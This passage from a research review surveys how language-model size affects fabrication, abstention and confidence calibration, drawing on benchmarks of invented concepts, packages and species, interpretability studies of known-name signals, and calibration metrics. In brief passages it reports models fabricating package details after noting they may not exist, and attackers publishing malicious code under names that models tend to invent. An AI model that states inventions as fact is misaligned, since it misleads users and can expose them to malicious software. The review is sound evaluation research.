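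On the content check, the judge agreed with two human annotators' consensus on 87.9% of claims. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%, so the judge is reasonably good. However, the comparison covers only about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions.

The table gives the hallucination rate without web search for three sizes of GPT-5 and three tiers of Claude 4.5.

| Subject | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
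|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 77.3% | 63.5% | 52.8% | 67.1% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| Research papers | 96.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Medical guidelines | 95.3% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Programming | 71.0% | 54.7% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% |
| Average | 85.1% | 75.9% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 65.6% | 60.0% |

The average fabrication rate falls with each increase in model size in both families. Most of the drop comes from law and programming. From GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, the rate falls by more than 20 percentage points in each of these domains, but by only 6 on research papers and 3 on medical guidelines. Larger models help least when the answer depends on the contents of a particular document, which fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that size mostly improves recall of well-known subjects.

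Programming languages allow a rough comparison of common and rare knowledge within one subject. GPT-5-nano hallucinated in 56.7% of answers about Python, which is very widely used, and 84.7% of answers about Elixir, which is much less common. GPT-5's rates were 28.7% for Python, about half of GPT-5-nano's, and 62.0% for Elixir, only about a quarter lower. The Claude models don't follow this pattern. Haiku hallucinated in 67.3% of answers about Elixir and Opus in 23.3%, close to Opus's 20.0% for Python.

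The absolute rates are high partly because the judge is strict and partly because the task demands details. On research questions, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims failed the source check and 83.9% failed the content check. Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles appear all over the web but the details are usually only in the full text, so a model can name a real paper and still invent its findings. With web search, Opus 4.5's average rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2%.

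HalluHard's rate is the share of a model's claims that fail the check. The judge ignores whatever the model declined to claim, so the rate is neither an error share nor a guess rate, and the formula for splitting a gap doesn't work on these figures. A model could score well because it knows more, or because it claims less despite knowing less. Fan and colleagues cite Ravichander and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models usually hallucinate less when they should answer, but not necessarily when they should refuse.

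#### Answer length and reasoning

Fan and colleagues argue that models that reason more write longer, more detailed answers and so risk more errors. Their figures on legal questions support this only in part. As Opus 4.5's effort setting went from low to high, the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073, while its hallucination rate fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%. GPT-5.2 cited the most sources at its highest setting, where its hallucination rate was lowest, at 25.7%, compared with 46.4% with reasoning off.

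Longer answers contain more fabrications in total. If about 45% of claims are false at any length, an answer with twice as many claims has about twice as many false ones. HalluHard doesn't measure this total because the researchers checked at most five claims per answer. The total may matter more to a reader than the rate, since a single invented court case can ruin a legal brief.

In the three subjects that required citations, the error rate tended to rise as a conversation went on, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer to a research question reappeared later. The rate fell in programming, where follow-up questions tended to become narrower.

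#### Niche items and invented ones

The researchers also wrote 350 short questions to find out when models abstain. For art and research, they compared real but little-known items with items that don't exist, using the same question templates. One question asks for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asks which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by Aisha K. Belmonte, an artwork the researchers made up. The real papers in this test had fewer than 50 citations.

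Models abstained more often on the invented items and fabricated more often on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title does not appear in the training text, whereas an obscure real one appears just often enough for the model to recognise it and guess. The guess has some chance of being right, which is the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

The test is small, with 50 questions in each group, and it doesn't check this explanation against training data. A model may also refuse an invented title because it sounds odd. Still, the result is a reason not to use made-up names as a stand-in for rare facts when measuring how often a model fabricates, since a model could refuse every made-up name and still invent the dimensions of a real painting.

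Models abstained far more often on short questions than on long ones. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often, particularly on the real, obscure items, while DeepSeek's models abstained less often.

### Models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters in 30 languages

GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku are small only relative to their families. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested models that are small in absolute terms. It used 51,133 questions in 30 languages and 11 open-weight models from six families. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and the models answered without seeing them.

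A detector, which the researchers had trained on top of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, then read each answer beside the article and marked the hallucinated words. Such a detector makes mistakes in both directions, so they corrected its counts. If *H* is the number of words it marks, *N* the number of words in the answers, *P* the share of marked words that really are hallucinated and *R* the share of hallucinated words that it marks, then

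$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{P\times H}{R\times N}$$

In the five languages with human annotations, precision (*P*) averaged about 69% and recall (*R*) about 63%. If the detector marks 1,000 of 10,000 words as hallucinated, about 690 of them actually are. Those 690 are 63% of all the hallucinated words, so the total is about 1,095 and the corrected rate is about 11%.

The corrected rates averaged between 7% and 12% of words, depending on the model. Models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters hallucinated significantly more than those of 7 to 9 billion (*p* = 0.01), but this pattern did not hold in every family. The smaller Llama and Qwen models had higher rates than their larger versions, the larger Gemma model had a higher rate than the smaller one, and the two EuroLLM models did not differ significantly. Both Gemma models had lower rates than any of the others.

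The *p*-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers made 15 estimates for each model by combining three versions of the detector with five sets of answers. These repeated measurements make each model's rate more certain but add no new models. Two families showed the expected pattern, one showed the reverse and one showed neither, so the study only modestly supports a general rule about size.

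Ul Islam and colleagues found that the gap between small and large models was wider for models that officially support more languages and for longer answers. Across languages, answer length had almost no correlation with the hallucination rate (−0.05), so longer answers had more hallucinated words but not a higher share of them. This agrees with Opus 4.5's results on legal questions.

They also report that models supporting more languages hallucinate more, with a correlation of 0.88 (*p* = 0.049). These figures correspond to only five data points. Gemma, which officially supports only English, is at one end of the trend and differs from the other models in many ways besides language support.

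The study is a weak test of rare facts because the researchers chose articles of at least 2,000 characters with a record of collaborative editing, which excludes most obscure subjects. The questions and the detector both relied on the article's opening summary. The researchers told human annotators to treat a claim that the reference can't confirm as a kind of hallucination, so a true detail from further down the page could count against a model. If larger models include more of these details, the study understates their advantage.

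### The limits of comparisons across families

Model families differ in many ways besides size. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, had an average hallucination rate of 80.1% on HalluHard with reasoning on, slightly higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's. This doesn't show that larger models fabricate more, because the two companies used different training text and post-training, and Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's size.

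Even among one developer's models, other changes can matter as much as size. GPT-5's HalluHard average was 13.3 points lower than GPT-5-nano's. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2, a newer model in the same line, averaged 13.0 points lower than GPT-5. Turning reasoning on lowered GPT-5's average from 71.8% to 64.8%, a larger drop than the one from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.

The reasoning settings also differ across the HalluHard table. The Claude models ran at their default high setting, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini at a minimal one, and GPT-5 with reasoning off. Comparing Haiku with GPT-5-mini therefore mixes the effect of reasoning with the other differences between the models. Reasoning can't explain the trend within the GPT-5 family, since the two smaller models had slightly more of it than the largest and still did worse. The two Claude models in the AA-Omniscience comparison come from different generations,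 4.5 and 4.1, so some of the 22-point difference in their guess rates may not be due to size.

AA-Omniscience is also biased because the researchers used leading models' results to make sure the questions were hard. The test therefore leaves out many facts that large models can recall and small ones probably can't, which should shrink the gap in accuracy between them. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that its phrasing might favour models from the same family.

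These problems weaken the finding on accuracy much less than they weaken any finding on guessing. Accuracy rises with size across open-weight models from many developers with different training methods, and it is hard to think of another difference between the models that would produce the same trend. The guess rate, however, differs by 56 points between two Liquid AI models of the same size, far more than it differs between Haiku and Opus 4.1. Comparing a small model from one company with a large model from another therefore can't show whether size affects guessing. Isolating the effect of size would require models of different sizes with the same training text and post-training. Hron and colleagues trained such a set on the Knowledge Graph, but their models had no way to abstain.

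## Recognising an unfamiliar or non-existent name

Whether a model answers or declines a question about an obscure person depends not only on its size but also partly on a step between reading the name and starting its reply. Some researchers have looked for this step inside models, while others have measured its results by asking models about things that do not exist.

### A signal for known names in Gemma 2

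As a language model processes text, it represents each word as a list of a few thousand numbers, which every layer updates. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a sum of a few components chosen from many thousands. People can often tell what a component stands for, such as a topic or a tone. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to look for components that track whether the model has facts about a name.

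They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete sentences about them, such as one that ends just before the name of the director of *12 Angry Men*. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded everything in between. For each component they then calculated a separation score:

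$$s=\text{share of known names that activate it}-\text{share of unknown names that activate it}$$

A component that responded to every known name and no unknown one would score 1. Swapping the two terms gives the score for detecting unknown names. To find components that work for names of any kind, the researchers ranked the components by their lowest score across the four types.

The components that best distinguished known from unknown names were in the middle layers. A known-name component responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-name component responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name component was active more often and the known-name component less often.

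A component could respond to unknown names without having any effect on the reply, so Ferrando and colleagues intervened in the chat version of the model. Each component has a direction *d* in the space of internal states, and adding a multiple of it imitates a stronger signal:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d$$

The researchers added either the known-name or the unknown-name direction to the model's internal state at the last word of the name and at the markers that close the user's turn. The added vector was about twice as long as the state itself, which is a large change. With the unknown-name direction added, Gemma 2 2B refused almost 100% of questions about unknown names of all four types, and it also declined to say where LeBron James was born. The known-name direction lowered refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to say that Wilson Brown was born on 1 August 1994.

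A second intervention removed the signal. From every weight matrix *W* that writes to the internal state, the researchers subtracted the part that points along *d*, a row vector of length 1:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-Wd^{\top}d$$

After this change no part of the model could write the unknown-name signal, and refusals fell sharply.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the directions they found controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal. Even a small model, with 2 billion parameters, already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones after pretraining. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but three models are too few to show a trend with size.

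The same signal also affects whether the model retrieves a fact. In the later layers, components called attention heads copy facts from the last word of the name to the place where the answer begins. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced these heads' attention to the name, even when the name was famous, and adding the known-name direction increased it.

Gemma's replies about whether it knew a name did not reliably reflect its internal signals. When Ferrando and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the model was sure it knew a given name, it leaned towards yes even for unknown names, and strengthening the signals shifted the reply only a little. In the older Gemma 2B chat model, another component, which responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation" in ordinary text, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 among the questions the model did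 answer. The model therefore gave wrong answers despite some internal indication that they were wrong.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the smallest tier of its family. The model declines by default because features (components much like Gemma's) that represent being unable to answer are active whenever a user asks something. Features for well-known names suppress those features, so the model answers "basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. The name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger this suppression, so the model apologises and says it can find no record of him.

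Without the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball", as one would expect from next-word training. The researchers could make the chat model guess too. When they raised the activity of the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, it replied that he plays chess. Lowering the "can't answer" or "unknown name" features also made it invent a sport.

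Pushing the model the other way worked less well. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the Jordan question only sometimes made the model sound unsure, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make it refuse. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' natural activity, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

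### Half-familiar names

Both mechanisms respond mainly to the name rather than to the particular fact the user wants. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their colleagues, it replied that it could not confidently name one. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write.

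Karpathy's name activated some of the "known" features, though less strongly than Michael Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model refused to answer. The name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, but the model could not recall a paper by him, so it gave a plausible title instead.

This makes models more likely to fabricate facts about half-familiar names than about unknown ones. A person's name appears in every text about them but their birthday appears in few, so a model probably learns to recognise the name well before it stores most of the facts. The refusal stays on for a name absent from the training data, and the model usually has the facts about a very famous one. For a half-familiar name, the refusal is off but the fact is missing. Fan and colleagues found that models fabricate more about real niche items than about invented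 ones, which fits this account. A small model might have a wider range of half-familiar names if it recognises nearly as many names as a large one but stores fewer facts about each. Neither interpretability study tested this possibility.

### Invented concepts in PhantomBench

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measured how models respond to 62,411 concepts that do not exist. Any specific information about such a concept is false, so nobody has to look up a correct answer. Because accuracy is zero by construction, the error share equals the guess rate, and knowledge does not contribute to the result.

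The set contains 36,901 invented technical terms and 25,510 invented names of events, works and places. To make a term, a program joins parts of two real words and puts the result into a real phrase. For example, it combines "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which then replaces "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". To make a name, it joins a common pattern such as "Methods in" to a rarer phrase from the same category, such as "Intelligent Human". The program then searches for each term and name, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a public training corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. It discards any that appear even once.

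A phrase can be missing from Dolma and still make sense. Levamisole is a real drug, so the generated term "levamisole dermatitis" reads naturally as a rash caused by the drug, and a model that explains it that way is hardly inventing anything. Real names coined after Dolma's 2023 cutoff can also be counted as non-existent. To two people who rated samples, the invented names seemed about as plausible as rare real ones but less specific, averaging 2.6 out of 5 for specificity against 3.6. The ratings showed no significant difference for terms, but that comparison included only 10 real terms, and the raters' agreement on the plausibility of terms was close to chance.

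Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each reply as abstaining or not. Its labels agreed with those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The table gives the share of replies that did not abstain, by type of question, for six open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The last column and bottom row are calculated from the published averages, which weight the 17 source categories equally.

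| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
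| All six | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% |

Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the six models, fabricated ten times as often as Llama 3.1 8B. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, it answered North Tarrytown, New York, and gave the crash a second name. Its smaller predecessor, Gemma 2 9B, fabricated less than a quarter as often.

#### Asking whether a thing exists

On average, models wrongly accepted an invented concept in 16.2% of replies when asked whether it existed, and explained it in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Gemma 3 raises both averages. Without it they are 10.2% and 22.8%, so the second rate is still more than double the first. A question about meaning assumes that the concept exists, and models often accept that assumption.

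Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, since it gave a date for only 1.4% of the concepts but accepted the existence of 10.0%. The grading may explain part of this gap, because a reply that treats the concept as real but says it has no particular date counts as an abstention, even though it leaves the user believing in the concept.

Abstentions can contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made checkable claims about related things. Of those 23, 11 included something false or non-existent.

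#### Size within a family

The researchers tested two model families at several sizes on a subset of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names. The rates below are averages over the four question types.

| Model | Invented terms | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.2% | 19.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 9.6% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3% | 5.1% |
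| Llama 3 70B | 22.3% | 21.0% |

Among the small Qwen models, the fabrication rate falls with each increase in size, but the 32B model does about as badly on names as the 1.7B one. When asked directly, the 32B model accepted the existence of only 8% of the invented names, but it gave a location for 43% of them, so it could often reject a name but still failed to when the question assumed the name was real. Llama 3 70B fabricated about twice as often as the 8B model on terms and four times as often on names. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable closed model, averaged 31.8% on the names, worse than every Qwen and Llama model in the table.

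Among models of the same size, post-training on specialist text had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, fabricated explanations or details for 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral 7B fabricated more often than the Mistral model it came from (76% against 67%), and so did the legal model SaulLM 7B (90% against 64%).

#### Invented names as a stand-in for rare ones

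Jung and Gonen compared the invented concepts with rare real ones, which had at most 15 matches in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare concepts, but only 0.322 with those on common concepts (at least 500 matches). Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for instance by saying they were unsure or suggesting a similar name.

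The 64 combinations come from only eight models, so they are far from independent. The correlation shows that models that abstain more on invented concepts tend to abstain more on rare ones, but it does not show that the two rates are equal. The result is therefore compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding on niche items. Invented names are a reasonable way to rank models by how readily they guess, but not to estimate how often each one fabricates about rare things. The comparison also does not show how many of the answers on rare concepts were right.

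Models that often abstain on invented concepts also tend to abstain more than other models on common ones. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the three best in the first table, all show this. Llama also declined most of Bang and colleagues' questions. Its low fabrication rate therefore partly reflects a general reluctance to answer, although most models still abstained more on invented concepts than on common ones. Some abstentions on common concepts are reasonable, since a model may correctly reply that a well-known term has no date or place.

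### Invented software packages

A programmer may ask a model for code that uses a software package nobody ever published. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 impossible programming requests and 91 similar ones that have a solution. Some of the impossible requests contradict a mathematical result, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others name a plausible package, function or setting that does not exist. They ran 17 open-weight models, from 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, once on every request. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

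| Size of model | All requests | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible non-existent names | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B or less (4 models) | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B or more (5 models) | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models fabricate less overall, and far less on theoretical impossibilities. They fabricate only slightly less on invented JavaScript and Rust packages, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, fabricated on all 22 of those requests. When asked for an invented JavaScript package called dotenv-vault-lite, it gave installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip.

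A likely reason is that textbooks state mathematical limits many times, whereas no text states that serde_ultra is not a Rust package, so the model would have to infer this from never having seen the name. The name also contains serde, a real and popular package, which makes it half-familiar in the same way as Karpathy's. Models handled visible mistakes much better. Across all sizes, they fabricated on 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, compared with 94% of requests with a correctly spelled JavaScript package that does not exist. Attackers can exploit this by publishing malicious code under one of these unused names that models tend to accept.

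The size groups also differ in release date and numerical precision. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. Every model up to 32B ran in a compressed 4-bit form, while the larger ones ran at full precision. Comparisons within model families conflict on whether larger models fabricate less. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B and 120B share a training recipe, and both fabricated on 46% of requests overall, with rates of 79% and 80% on plausible names. Qwen2.5-Coder fabricated on 69% of requests at 7B and 37% at 32B.

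In 19% of fabrications, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. The share was 4% for the two oldest models and 29% for the three that fabricated least. These figures are rough, because the judge matched human labels for this behaviour only 67% of the time. Still, they suggest that a model can detect a problem and fail to act on it, as Gemma did when it answered despite internal signs of error.

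Fabrication rates also varied with the wording of the request. Models fabricated on 64% of requests that presented the task as writing internal documentation and on 43% of those from someone learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so differences between the tasks may account for some of the gap. Unlike in PhantomBench, caution led to almost no unnecessary refusals, with only one among 1,547 replies to solvable requests.

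### Made-up bacteria

Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, asked 57 models about 200 invented species. They used four recipes of 50 names each, which range from obviously false to convincing:

- two English words, such as Blue Apple
- two Latin words, such as *Corpus magnum*
- a real genus with an invented species, such as *Escherichia phantasmus*
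- an invented genus with a real species name, such as *Pseudobacterium coli*

The models only had to rate their own knowledge of each species as limited, intermediate or extensive, and two of the three prompts also let them reply that they had no information. The best frontier models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge on at most 0.5% of prompts, and the weakest models did so on about 65%. When claims of limited knowledge are included, the rates range from 0.5% to 92%.

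The contrast between frontier and weak models is suggestive, but it isn't a comparison by parameter count. The test also measures claimed familiarity, and a model that rates its knowledge as limited might still invent a habitat for the species if asked for one.

A model can do well on the invented names by claiming not to know any name it is given. Münch and colleagues therefore also had models rate their knowledge of thousands of real bacteria and compared the ratings with the number of Google results for each species. A model that always claimed ignorance would give *Escherichia coli* the same rating as a species that hardly anyone has written about, so its ratings would show no relationship to the number of results.

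## Confidence read from token probabilities and self-evaluation

A model that answers a question it should have declined may still have given its answer a low probability. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read that probability, and some companies also return it for closed models. Researchers can use it to measure confidence without asking the model for a percentage.

### Answer likelihood

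A model writes its answer one token at a time and gives each token a probability. The answer likelihood is the product of these probabilities. For a question *x* and an answer *y* with tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₜ,

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(w_t\mid x,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Every extra token shrinks the product, so long answers look less certain than short ones. Suppose a model answers "Lazar Ristovski", each word is one token, and the two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The likelihood is 0.54. If the model writes "The director was Lazar Ristovski" instead, and the first three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the likelihood drops to 0.22, although the claim is the same. The length-normalised likelihood corrects for this by averaging the logarithms:

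$$\log p_{\text{norm}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid x,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Converted back into a probability, it is 0.73 for the name and 0.74 for the sentence.

Questions with several right answers cause a problem that length normalisation can't fix. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, asked models questions such as to name one person who received a certain award in a given period. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48% to 62%, but its average confidence, based on token probabilities, fell from 78% to 71% because the model was dividing its probability among more right answers.

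Larger models are more prone to this. Confidence, measured by how often repeated answers agreed, fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 6 points for the 8-billion one. The researchers suggest that the larger model knows more of the right answers and alternates between them, which can make it look less sure.

### Asking whether an answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a paper from Anthropic, introduced P(True). The model first answers the question. A second prompt then shows it the question with the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability of the letter A as a share of the two letters:

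$$P(\text{True})=\frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.30 and B 0.10, P(True) is 0.75. Unlike the answer likelihood, this score doesn't fall just because the model could have phrased its answer in many other ways. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples made it reasonably well calibrated, but mostly didn't improve how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped on short questions, but less on programming and mathematics.

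P(True) is better than the answer likelihood in some tests and worse in others. On Wang and colleagues' questions with a single right answer, Llama-3.1-70B had an AUROC of 0.81 with token probabilities and 0.73 with P(True). *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) reports the opposite for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with an AUROC of 0.71 for P(True) and 0.48 for the answer likelihood. Popular misconceptions appear often in training text, which probably makes them likely answers even when the model can recognise them as false.

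### Choosing among sampled answers

Kapikiran and colleagues also tested methods in which the model answers each question four times, with some randomness, and then compares its own answers. They took three methods from earlier work by Jie Ren and colleagues:

- Sample and Select lists the answers as options A to D and asks the model for the best one. The confidence is the logarithm of the chosen letter's probability.
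- Sample and Eval asks about each answer separately, as P(True) does, and keeps the one with the highest score.
- Hybrid chooses an answer by letter, then scores it with the separate question.

For Sample and Select and for Hybrid, the researchers also tried adding a fifth option, E, for "None of the above". The model's final answer is still one of the four candidates, but the probability of E serves as a warning:

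$$p(\text{none})=\frac{p(E)}{p(A)+p(B)+p(C)+p(D)+p(E)}$$

Sample and Select then uses −*p*(none) as its confidence, and Hybrid subtracts *p*(none) from the score of the chosen answer.

When asked which US state produces the most peaches, GPT-4.1 answered California three times in different words and Georgia once. Judged separately, the California answers each scored 0.98 or 0.99 and Georgia scored 0.42. Sample and Select divides its probability among the three versions of California, so its score partly reflects a choice of wording. This probably helps explain why its AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.58 across all the models and datasets. Adding a "None of the above" option to a method raised its AUROC in 26 of 30 comparisons.

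Kadavath and colleagues had found that replacing the last answer in multiple-choice exam questions with "None of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, because even their largest model chose it too rarely. Their models had to choose it when it was correct, whereas Kapikiran and colleagues only read its probability, which can still rise slightly when the other options are bad, even if the model hardly ever picks it.

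### The evidence that self-knowledge improves with size

The belief that larger models are better at assessing their own knowledge comes largely from Kadavath and colleagues, who tested models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. All four had the same architecture and training setup, and each was trained on 850 billion tokens, so this comparison isolates the effect of size better than comparisons between companies' products do.

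The models answered multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench, a large public collection of tasks, by giving the letter of an option. Expected calibration error (ECE) almost always fell as model size increased. The 52-billion-parameter model was also well calibrated when it had to label a proposed answer true or false, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were near 0 or 1.

P(True) also improved with model size on most tasks. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were more accurate than answers overall, and the gap widened with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that self-evaluation improves faster than the ability to answer.

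However, the gap can widen even if self-evaluation gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a small model's P(True) is above 0.5 for 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If 10% of its answers are right, keeping only those above 0.5 raises accuracy to 23%, a gain of 13 points. If a larger model has the same 80% and 30% rates but gets half of its answers right, the same filter raises its accuracy to 73%, a gain of 23 points.

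The researchers also trained the models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. The larger models were better calibrated on new trivia questions. After training on trivia only, they were also generally better at predicting which programming, arithmetic and story-completion questions they could answer. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.86 on trivia but 0.61 on story completion.

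They found that models of all sizes could more easily sort a small model's answers into right and wrong than a large model's. A small model's mistakes are probably cruder, so when models judge their own answers, a small model may get a higher AUROC than a large one without being a better judge.

### Calibration error on known facts

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, January 2026) tested a wider range of small models. It covered 21 models that predict the next word, with between 125 million and 12 billion parameters, and eight models of an older type that fills in blanks. The questions came from BEAR, a set of 7,731 Wikidata facts, each with a list of possible answers.

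For each possible answer, the researchers wrote a full statement, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" or "Balach Marri died in Iran", and computed the logarithm of its likelihood, ℓ. The model's answer was the most likely statement, and its confidence was that statement's share of the total likelihood:

$$C=\max_i\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

They measured calibration with a version of ECE that puts the same number of answers in each bin. They also reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence *c* and outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

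$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-o_i)^2$$

The best possible value is 0 for both calibration error and Brier score. A model with accuracy *a* that gives every answer confidence *a* has a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). The last column of the table lists this Brier score, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess |
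|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125 million | 15.6% | 0.299 | 0.241 | 0.132 |
| OPT | 6.7 billion | 42.8% | 0.154 | 0.187 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 15.5% | 0.395 | 0.303 | 0.131 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 53.9% | 0.193 | 0.185 | 0.248 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 37.6% | 0.170 | 0.190 | 0.235 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 62.2% | 0.086 | 0.130 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8 billion | 21.6% | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.169 |
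| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 51.0% | 0.114 | 0.155 | 0.250 |

Calibration error and Brier score are lower for the larger model in every family. The three models with fewer than 1 billion parameters do worse than a constant guess, so using their raw confidence without correction is worse than ignoring it. The four larger models do better than a constant guess.

Kissling and colleagues caution that the gains in calibration come mainly from higher accuracy rather than better-aligned confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence in the Gemma 3 family rose from about 55% in the smallest model to 73% in the largest, while accuracy rose from 16% to 54%, so the gap narrowed from about 39 points to 19.

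The Brier scores suggest that the ordering of answers also improved. The two Llama models in the table have the same constant-guess score, yet the larger one's Brier score is 0.06 lower. If overconfidence were the same in every bin, it would add about 0.029 (the square of 0.170) to the smaller model's score and 0.007 to the larger one's. This would account for only about a third of the difference, and better discrimination would have to account for the rest.

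On a second test, calibration got worse with size in some families. FACTOR asks a model to pick the true continuation of a passage from four options. Qwen3.5's accuracy rose from 46% at 2 billion parameters to 59% at 9 billion, but its calibration error rose from 0.189 to 0.284. These figures imply that the models were underconfident, with an average confidence of roughly 27% to 31%, barely above the 25% of a random guess. Confidence rose much less than accuracy, so the gap widened. As models grow, higher accuracy alone can therefore increase calibration error if confidence starts out too low, or reduce it if confidence starts out too high.

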